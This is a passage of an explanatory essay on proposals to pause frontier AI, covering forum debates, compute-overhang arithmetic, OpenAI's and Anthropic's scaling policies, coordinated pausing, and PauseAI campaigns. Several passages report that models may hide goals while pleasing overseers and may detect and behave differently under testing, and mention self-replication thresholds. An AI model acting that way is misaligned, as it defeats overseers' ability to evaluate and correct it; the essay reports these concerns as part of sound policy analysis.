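Supporters replied that frontier AI depends on physical equipment. Elmore pointed out that Nvidia had a near monopoly on the relevant chips and that few organisations could afford enough of them. The pausing countries could refuse to export chips to countries that did not join. Alexander reports that Manheim, in the comments under Belrose's essay, also cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Gerald Monroe replied that many countries had built nuclear weapons, and Manheim conceded that a full moratorium was harder than he had argued.

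Chips are bulkier than money and easier to track, so the comparison with tax havens probably overstates how quickly work would move. But export controls will restrain outsiders less as chips improve and algorithms need fewer of them. They are therefore a good reply for the first years of a pause but a poor one for a ban of several decades. The reply also applies only to countries, since a company that stops alone cannot control exports, and nothing prevents its engineers from joining a competitor in the same city.

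### What safety research loses

Belrose argued largely from the need for feedback. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they watch it fail, correct it and try again. A pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence of what would happen. Researchers then had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they relied on theory and philosophical argument. In her view, they produced little of use and some ideas that misled the field.

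Belrose was optimistic about the methods that had replaced theory. A developer can read and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training favours whatever improves the model's performance, and a secret plan to kill people does not help the model earn good ratings from users, so she expected training to remove such a plan. Critics in the comments, among them Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, replied that a model might learn to please whoever had power over it while keeping other goals, in which case good behaviour in training would show very little. The two sides did not resolve this.

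The years before 2020 are weaker evidence than they seem of how alignment research would go during a pause. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, which was far more useful to study than anything they had in 2015. Alexander had asked only a handful of alignment researchers, but they told him that GPT-4 still kept them fully occupied. Karnofsky also thought there was plenty left to learn from existing models. The argument that a pause would hold back alignment research gets stronger the longer the pause lasts, because researchers would at some point have learned all they could from those models.

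Bengio and colleagues later found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which partly supports both sides. Researchers could study that problem properly only because newer models existed, as Belrose would have predicted. But the finding also makes good behaviour under observation less reassuring than she took it to be.

When only some developers pause, others still produce newer models. Safety researchers at a company that paused could use a rival's model as ordinary customers do, but they could not inspect its connections or experiment with its training unless the rival published the weights. Belrose's hopes depended on that kind of access.

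### Pausing too early

Politicians and companies will not agree to stop many times, so campaigners may want to save the request for when it matters most. Alexander argued that a six-month pause just before AI becomes dangerous is worth more than an earlier one because researchers would have better models to study, a point Grace had already raised. An early pause might also discredit a later one. Karnofsky feared that if nothing terrible happened, people might feel that its supporters had "cried wolf", and progress afterwards could be faster than if nobody had paused.

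Others worried about the politics of asking for a pause. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) pointed out that people who block new housing say they want affordable, attractive homes, which is hard to argue with, instead of saying they oppose construction. Someone who openly asks for a pause gives up this advantage.

Elmore disagreed with people who wanted to wait before pausing. She argued that they could not know where the last safe point was, and that a pause just short of superintelligence would be fragile because a single violation could be fatal, so it was better to stop earlier. She also argued that campaigners had to start early because nobody knew how long it would take to win support and pass a law. Finally, she expected society to come to depend on advanced AI and to like using it, which would make a later pause harder to get.

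The third answer is the most convincing, though it supports campaigning early more than pausing early. A law could set the conditions for a pause now and take effect later. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett described such a scheme, in which a developer would run specific tests and pause only if its model failed them. He thought this might lead to many pauses, each as long as the danger required, rather than the single six-month pause requested in the March letter. The scheme solves the problem of timing only if the tests detect the danger, and a dangerous model may pass if it detects that it is being tested.

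Participants also disagreed about whether a pause uses up goodwill. Bensinger thought that once governments had paused AI, more ambitious pauses would become easier to imagine. Manheim argued that further pauses would become harder, because governments would need new evidence of danger to act again after the first pause expired, and slower progress would have produced less of that evidence.

### The compute overhang in numbers

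Hassabis's worry that computing power would build up during a moratorium and cause a jump at the end was also central to the forum debate. Belrose gave figures for better chips alone. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause that did not restrict hardware, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause.

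In one year, the same trend improves chips by only about a third, so over a short pause the number of chips companies buy matters much more than the quality of each chip. Suppose that the largest training run grows about fivefold a year, through better chips, larger purchases and longer runs, and that developers keep buying chips during a one-year pause. When the pause ends, they could go straight to training a model with five times the computation of the last one. After a six-month pause, the increase would be a little over twofold.

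The table follows this example for three years, with the largest run at the start counted as 1.

| Policy | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 5, reached gradually | 25 | 125 |
| One-year pause, chip purchases continue, all limits end at once | 1 | 1, then 5 in one step | 25 | 125 |
| One-year pause, no new chips until it ends | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
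| One-year pause, chip purchases continue, limit then rises fivefold a year | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| One-year pause, chip purchases continue, limit rises to catch up in two years | 1 | 1 | 11 | 125 |

If a pause doesn't limit chips and ends suddenly, it causes no lasting delay in the size of training runs, and developers skip the smaller models they might have learned from. Stopping all new chips prevents a jump in the size of training runs when the pause ends and keeps the year's delay. A looser cap that let the stock of chips grow by half during the pause would allow training runs to jump to one and a half times their previous size.

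A staged restart gives the same run sizes as a stop to new chips if the limit rises no faster than runs would have grown without a pause. Regulators could, for example, let each new run exceed the last by half and require three months of tests in between, which would allow about a fivefold increase in a year. Elmore mentioned a similar idea, from the researcher Jaime Sevilla, of a limit that rises on a schedule. But developers would always own enough chips for a run five times larger than the law allows, so the jump could still happen whenever a government gave in to pressure and lifted the limit. If the limit rises quickly enough to use up those chips within two years, runs grow about elevenfold a year. This illustrates Belrose's objection that a gradual phase-out only partly helps, because developers would still gain usable hardware faster than if nobody had paused. She also doubted that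 governments would manage a careful phase-out under political pressure.

Algorithms also improve during a pause. Barnett cited an estimate that, in computer vision, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every nine months. If language models improved at that rate, after a year the same chips could do the work of about two and a half times as many. A pause might slow this research, since developers would have fewer large models to try new ideas on, but Alexander expected the effect to be slight.

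The example probably overstates how bad the jump would be in some respects. Companies would need the new chips to run existing models for customers, and would have to cut those customers off to put every chip into one training run. A fivefold increase in computation also doesn't mean a fivefold increase in ability. Belrose herself argued that returns to computation diminish fairly sharply, which was one of her reasons for expecting gradual progress without a pause. If developers would have trained only one flagship model a year anyway, a fivefold step between models is normal.

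How much hardware accumulates also depends on what companies expect. Manheim noted that if they know a pause will last six months, they will keep building data centres and preparing data. If they are unsure whether a regulator will ever approve the next training run, they may waste money by doing so. Uncertainty about when a pause will end therefore reduces the overhang, though that uncertainty is also what worried Barnett about a pause.

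A limit on chips deals with the problem most directly, and Karnofsky's ideal pause included one, but it might be the hardest part to get. One commenter on *We're Not Ready* argued that a pause of more than ten years that covered hardware would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia, causing large losses of jobs and share value, and that the public would not accept this. Another thought much depended on the details, since the same companies could profit by building chips that let inspectors monitor their use. Some supporters of a pause preferred to let one international laboratory continue frontier work while everyone else stopped, to avoid a sudden restart.

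The overhang is a weaker argument against a unilateral pause by an ordinary competitor. Its rivals continue to build larger models, so when it resumes it mostly catches up with systems that already exist. The danger is greater when the leaders stop together. Belrose expected pressure to lift such a pause to grow as other countries caught up, and governments to lift it quickly. Stein-Perlman also feared that the United States would see China catching up and end the pause early, letting developers exploit the accumulated hardware. They would never get to do so if the pause lasted, as supporters might hope, until artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) had arrived, with the final progress coming from better algorithms or limited, permitted increases in computation.

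### The case for stopping alone

Even campaigners for a pause seldom asked anyone to stop alone. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in 2025, Elmore discussed the researcher Carl Shulman, whom another forum user had cited as someone who thought a pause would increase risk. Shulman had told her he meant that unilateral pauses would be bad. She still "kind of" disagreed with him, but added that PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt, did not advocate unilateral pauses.

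Bensinger came closest to making the case for pausing without everyone in 2023. He agreed with Manheim that a pause should eventually be multilateral, but thought that if the leading companies suspended work, this might give the world years to arrange a global pause. Even a few months could be decisive if governments used them. When one developer pauses, the rest also face less competitive pressure, and if that developer is the leader, laboratories that copy it have less to copy. Alexander thought that China had so far only copied American advances, though he did not know how long that would last. Even Belrose assumed that AI would improve somewhat more slowly in countries outside a pause. The benefit shrinks if customers, staff and chips go to a rival, and a pause by a company that is not near the front may slow nobody else down.

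Stopping can also set an example. Bensinger cited the scientists who voluntarily restricted their own recombinant DNA research, apparently without much cheating. The comparison is imperfect because those biologists did not have competitors ready to take their customers. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose wrote that supporters could call a local pause a stop-gap on the way to a global one, but they still had to say whether it would be better than nothing if no global pause followed. Alexander suggested starting with a treaty negotiation and signing only if enough other countries did. This avoids the risk of stopping alone, but an offer to negotiate is weaker evidence of commitment than a halt that requires sacrifice.

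A warning is more believable when the people giving it make a sacrifice to act on it. A company that says its technology might kill everyone, but keeps building it, gives people reason to doubt that it means it. Elmore thought that safety researchers who worked for AI companies raised the same doubt, because most people don't expect anyone to help build a dangerous thing in order to protect them from it. Karnofsky's hopes for an American moratorium also depended on the sacrifice making the warning more believable to other governments.

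Manheim objected that outsiders could not tell whether a company had stopped. It might announce a pause and only delay its releases a little. Bensinger thought this too cynical, since many employees would have to keep quiet about a plain public lie. He said that if DeepMind announced a halt in enough detail, he could easily become 75 per cent confident that it was true, though 95 per cent might be hard. Confidence of 75 per cent might be enough to impress the public, but a rival deciding whether to give up its own lead would probably want more.

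A company might also stop because it does not want to take part. Bensinger observed that shutting down is a foolproof way for a company to avoid being the one that destroys the world. This reason would apply even if rivals built the same system a month later. People who judge an action only by its results will give it little weight in that case, since everyone would still die. Others think that a person who helps to cause a disaster is responsible for it even if somebody else would have taken their place.

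## 2023 to February 2026: companies promise to stop, then add conditions

By the time of the forum debate, which was about pauses no company had agreed to, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised in writing to stop under certain conditions, even if other companies did not. Both later loosened these promises, largely because of the argument that stopping alone helps the least careful developers.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

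OpenAI made the older promise in its 2018 charter. It feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building it first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

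This was a promise to stop competing and help the other project continue. OpenAI would have stopped only for a careful developer, so stopping would not have put a careless one in the lead. But OpenAI would have decided for itself which rivals were careful, and the promise could not apply while OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, and success at that would make it less likely ever to step aside.

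Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026. That month Altman wrote on his blog that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help a rival finish first, however careful that rival is. The original charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

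### How Anthropic's policy worked

Anthropic's promise was much more detailed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic took the idea from the safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised to build more capable models only as long as its precautions kept up. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning events caused directly by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

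Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk, and Anthropic put its own Claude 2 there. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It also reached level 3 if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

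Each level required two kinds of safeguards. Anthropic needed containment measures, which protected against theft or escape, before it trained or stored a model at that level. It needed deployment measures, which protected against misuse, before anyone used the model. At level 3, containment meant that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, and that a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could deploy the model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from it and failed.

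Anthropic would test a model whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Because a model might become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. For example, if the danger began at 60 units, the warning should come at 10. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at 9 units would be tested again by 36, well short of 60.

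If a test gave a warning and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too sensitive, the company could write a better one, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during that time.

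Anthropic's promise to pause depended on a danger sign and not on what rivals did, so any resulting pause would have been unilateral. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic said in a footnote to the policy that when it measured how much risk its own model added, it would not treat other companies' dangerous models as part of the background, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules substantially after consulting governments.

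### "Pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, recommended this approach to campaigners in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed the campaign for a pause but thought its demand was too vague for anyone to carry out. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of when it should end, and should therefore ask companies to write that condition into their policies and governments to make it law. He also expected companies to accept a scaling policy more readily than an immediate pause, because they would be giving up possible future profits rather than present ones. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could accept it too, because the policy would never require a stop if they were right.

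Hubinger did not think voluntary promises would be enough. He hoped most companies would make them first and governments would then impose the same standard on everyone, because he thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of firms have accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it. Before scaling up any model that might be capable of taking over, developers would have to show that they understood its inner workings well enough to rule out hidden goals. If nobody could do this, everybody would have to wait until somebody could. He added that this was the best approach even for people who wanted a complete stop, because they could get one by setting conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

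His plan avoids pausing too early, because developers stop only when a test gives a warning. But until governments act, each company writes its own tests and grades its own results. Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, the chief executive and a designated staff member made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but did not need approval from either. A participant in the forum dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" on the most important questions. Some campaigners also complained that researchers who privately wanted all work on artificial general intelligence to stop were publicly praising policies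 that let it continue.

Anthropic's later changes gave the critics some support. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, because it thought too few employees were capable of such theft to affect the risk much. That same month it applied level 3 safeguards to a model for the first time. Its reasons for these changes may have been sound, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree with them.

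The policy did affect how Anthropic behaved. The company built better filters against requests for help with biological weapons to comply with it, and applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits to minor breaches in the first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. But when the company later listed the policy's successes, it did not mention stopping any training run.

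Early in 2025, a reader of Hubinger's essay found it mostly reasonable but thought voluntary policies were unlikely to make a company stop unilaterally until it could reach a broadly reasonable level of safety. The reader thought "pauses done right" might be a fair description if international regulation enforced the policies. Hubinger answered that government regulation had been the second step of his plan. The reader no longer saw a likely way to get good policies from 80 per cent of companies in time, or to get lasting regulation in the United States even if every company had a good policy.

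### When one failed test stops everyone

Hubinger relied on governments to stop the developers who would not stop themselves. Jonas Schuett and his colleague Jide Alaga, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), worked out how a dangerous result at one company could stop the others as well. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), describe five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or developing biological weapons.
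2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. The other developers are told of the failure, and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
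5. Developers resume the paused work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

A developer that discovers a danger under this scheme loses time but keeps its position, because its closest competitors stop too. Honest testing therefore puts it at less of a disadvantage than it would under a policy like Anthropic's. But any developer may have to stop because of another developer's test, so it has a reason to insist that its own model isn't similar. Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as similar and how bad a result has to be to trigger a pause, though they thought the threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private so that they could still restrict access.

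The scheme has four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure pushes the other developers to join. In the second, the developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett thought that using an auditor or another third party to pass on warnings might avoid some of the competition law problems that arise when rivals agree to stop work.

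The first version does little to solve the problem of stopping alone, because a company that ignores a rival's warning risks only its reputation. The other versions could solve it for the developers they cover, but a contract does not bind companies that refuse to sign it, and a national law does not bind foreign companies.

### Seoul, and the first exceptions for rivals

In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and a Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

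Many more companies had now promised to stop, but each set its own threshold, and if one company reached its threshold, the others had no duty to act. The commitments were also voluntary. The first company to reach its threshold would therefore have to choose between stopping alone and breaking its word.

Five months later, a footnote to version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy gave the company a way to avoid this choice. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards because its models would add only a little more risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. The footnote therefore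 weakened its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, sixteen months before the rewrite that made the news.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar provision to its *Preparedness Framework*, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" danger level, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. A model is Critical for self-improvement if, for example, it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be sufficient for such a model, and promised to halt further development until it had.

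But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge any adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The halt on Critical models lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a lower standard could end it sooner.

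These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, which applied even before the rival had passed the threshold and did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival. Still, a developer could remain safer than a careless rival while taking few precautions itself. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, the least careful one could gradually lower everyone else's standards. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met it, on the advice of an internal group. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment", and pointed out that OpenAI had yet to decide how to respond to Critical capabilities.

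### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its policy. It had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

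Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

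The first promise is close to what Scott Alexander called a surgical pause. Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that people worried about existential risk fear most. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Under version 3.0, by contrast, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is unsure how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

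Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more openness, which may help outsiders learn about the risks it takes but doesn't let them make it stop. It sets public safety goals and publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain this in the report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Outside experts must review reports on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

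Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that a developer who pauses alone lets the least careful developers take the lead. It added that the careful ones would then be unable to continue their safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

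Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the new policy. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

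Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models became this capable, governments would see the danger and help. Instead, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

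The last reason is a weak one for dropping the promise, because the old policy was meant to require Anthropic to stop if adequate safeguards were impossible. Ambiguous tests make it harder to persuade other companies to act, but they do not make Anthropic's own models any safer. The case for version 3.0 therefore depends on the claim that the world would be less safe if Anthropic stopped alone. That may be true, but critics had made the same claim before Anthropic published its first policy, and the company promised to stop anyway.

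Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises could be trusted. He asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic could not. Anthropic could reply that it had always called the policy a living document and had published a procedure for changing it. Semafor reported that one of its board members wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a binding promise is meant to stop a company from changing its mind when the promise becomes difficult to keep. Rivals and governments have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw at that point.

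The rewrite also supports Irving's doubts about conditional promises, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. In some ways the policy did what Hubinger had hoped, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to write and publish them. Those requirements, as Anthropic describes them, are much weaker than the hard limit on scaling that he wanted governments to impose.

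In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

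## 2023 to early 2026: campaigners for a worldwide halt and the treaty they propose

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors do, whereas campaigners for a worldwide halt want governments to stop every developer at once. These campaigners began to organise within weeks of the March 2023 letter. By the end of 2025, some of them had drafted a treaty detailed enough to specify how many chips a company could own without declaring them to inspectors.

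### The groups and what they ask for

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. He thought alignment research was falling behind the research that makes AI more capable. His group protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month and outside Britain's AI safety summit in the autumn. In May 2024, before the Seoul summit, supporters protested in thirteen countries.

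PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty banning the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, unless their safety can be guaranteed. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would approve large training runs and new releases. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had over a trillion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to be more capable. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in images, could continue. PauseAI also wants strong democratic control over any superintelligence, even a safe one, because it considers the technology too powerful for one company or country.

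Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, a separate organisation that also campaigns for a treaty. Her *Pause World* describes life after such a treaty. She favours oversight by a body like the United Nations, but thinks even an agreement between the United States and China alone would be an improvement, because it would represent more of the world's people and reduce the pressure to build recklessly.

StopAI, a group in the San Francisco area known for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. PauseAI would also never allow such systems to be trained if alignment is impossible, which it accepts may be the case. ControlAI, based in London, concentrates on persuading legislators to prohibit superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, spent most of its history on the theory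 of alignment and now argues for a halt. Its researchers wrote the draft treaty.

### Whether campaigners want anyone to stop alone

On its proposal page, PauseAI tells individual countries that they "can and should implement this measure right now". It singles out the United States, and California in particular, as the home of nearly all the leading companies. But it adds that nobody can expect a country or company to risk its competitive advantage for long if others carry on, so the pause has to be global. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* likewise calls for a treaty because the group does not expect any single company or country to pause. PauseAI would thus approve of a government pausing alone, but its plan does not depend on this.

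A forum user asked Elmore whether the words "right now" meant that PauseAI supported unilateral pauses. She answered that the sentence referred to everyone's moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do. Speaking for herself and not her organisation, she added that a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause. She argued that if the United States stopped, its competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights.

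Carl Shulman disagreed with her in the same discussion. He thought governments could stop their own companies from racing, and he supported international agreements to do so. But without an agreement strong enough to last, he expected an American slowdown to narrow the gap with China, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most. He compared the issue to nuclear weapons, where he favours treaties to reduce arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

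Another participant suggested that if one country paused, the other might gain a large enough lead to be careful. It might also feel less rushed and pause too, or slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman agreed that copying mattered to some extent but still expected the gap to close. He also thought most of the slowing would come early, when it was least valuable.

Shulman advised campaigners to avoid intermediate goals that would do harm if the global agreement never came. This is a serious problem for PauseAI, because a campaign for a worldwide halt might succeed in only one country. Elmore answered that campaigners who call a treaty unrealistic make it more so, and that they should ask for everything they want. She may be right about bargaining, but her advice doesn't reduce the harm Shulman fears if the bargaining fails.

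MIRI's researchers expect a unilateral pause to achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The researchers are unsure how far any of these developers is from superintelligence.

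### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in early September 2025. *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reproduces his statement, in which he called the race between AI companies an emergency and asked people to take experts' warnings about it seriously. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported on 14 September that Anthropic had not publicly responded and that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quotes him as saying that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation."

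Michaël Trazzi started a second hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind in London, in support of Reichstadter, and Denys Sheremet joined him. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asks Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind will stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agree to do the same.

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop, or at least to explain why it wouldn't. If Anthropic had agreed to stop and nobody had followed, the result would have been a unilateral pause. Trazzi asked DeepMind only for a conditional commitment, which would not have required it to slow down until every major rival had agreed. This made his demand much harder to refuse on the ground that stopping alone helps less careful developers.

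Observers argued online about whether the promise would be worth anything. One reader who was sceptical of the hunger strikes still called the demand clever, because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by agreeing and the campaign would get good publicity. Others replied that the promise would have no practical effect, because the companies would never all agree unless the American government made them. One of them also objected that a hunger strike makes whoever refuses look like a villain, which seemed harsh for such a modest demand. Even a promise that never took effect could have some use if several chief executives made it, because each would find it harder to blame the others for the race, and governments would know that the industry might accept a rule binding everyone.

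Hassabis came close to granting the request four months later. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies worldwide were willing to pause. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes an account by the journalist Robert Wright. He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence approached.

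Hassabis's answer was still weaker than what Trazzi had asked for. He said he would probably advocate a pause if everybody complied, as Chang's question assumed, but he did not say that DeepMind would halt. He had not clearly changed his mind, since he had rejected the 2023 letter largely because not everybody would comply. But in 2023 he had also feared that chips would pile up during a long moratorium, and he did not raise this worry in the quoted reply.

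In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. His condition for a slowdown was now the discovery of a danger rather than the consent of every rival, but he still wanted the laboratories to slow down together.

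### A book and a statement

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same month as the hunger strikes. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone will die. If they are right, it matters little who builds it first, as Rob Bensinger had said in the 2023 forum debate. Their argument therefore weakens the main objection to a unilateral pause, but it also implies that such a pause would not be enough.

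Most people who worry about extinction are less certain than this, so Scher and colleagues base their case for a treaty on about a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which they say many experts accept. They point out that regulators in fields such as nuclear power take strict measures against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Geoffrey Hinton, who had refused to sign the 2023 letter, also signed. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Amodei,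 who had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023, did not.

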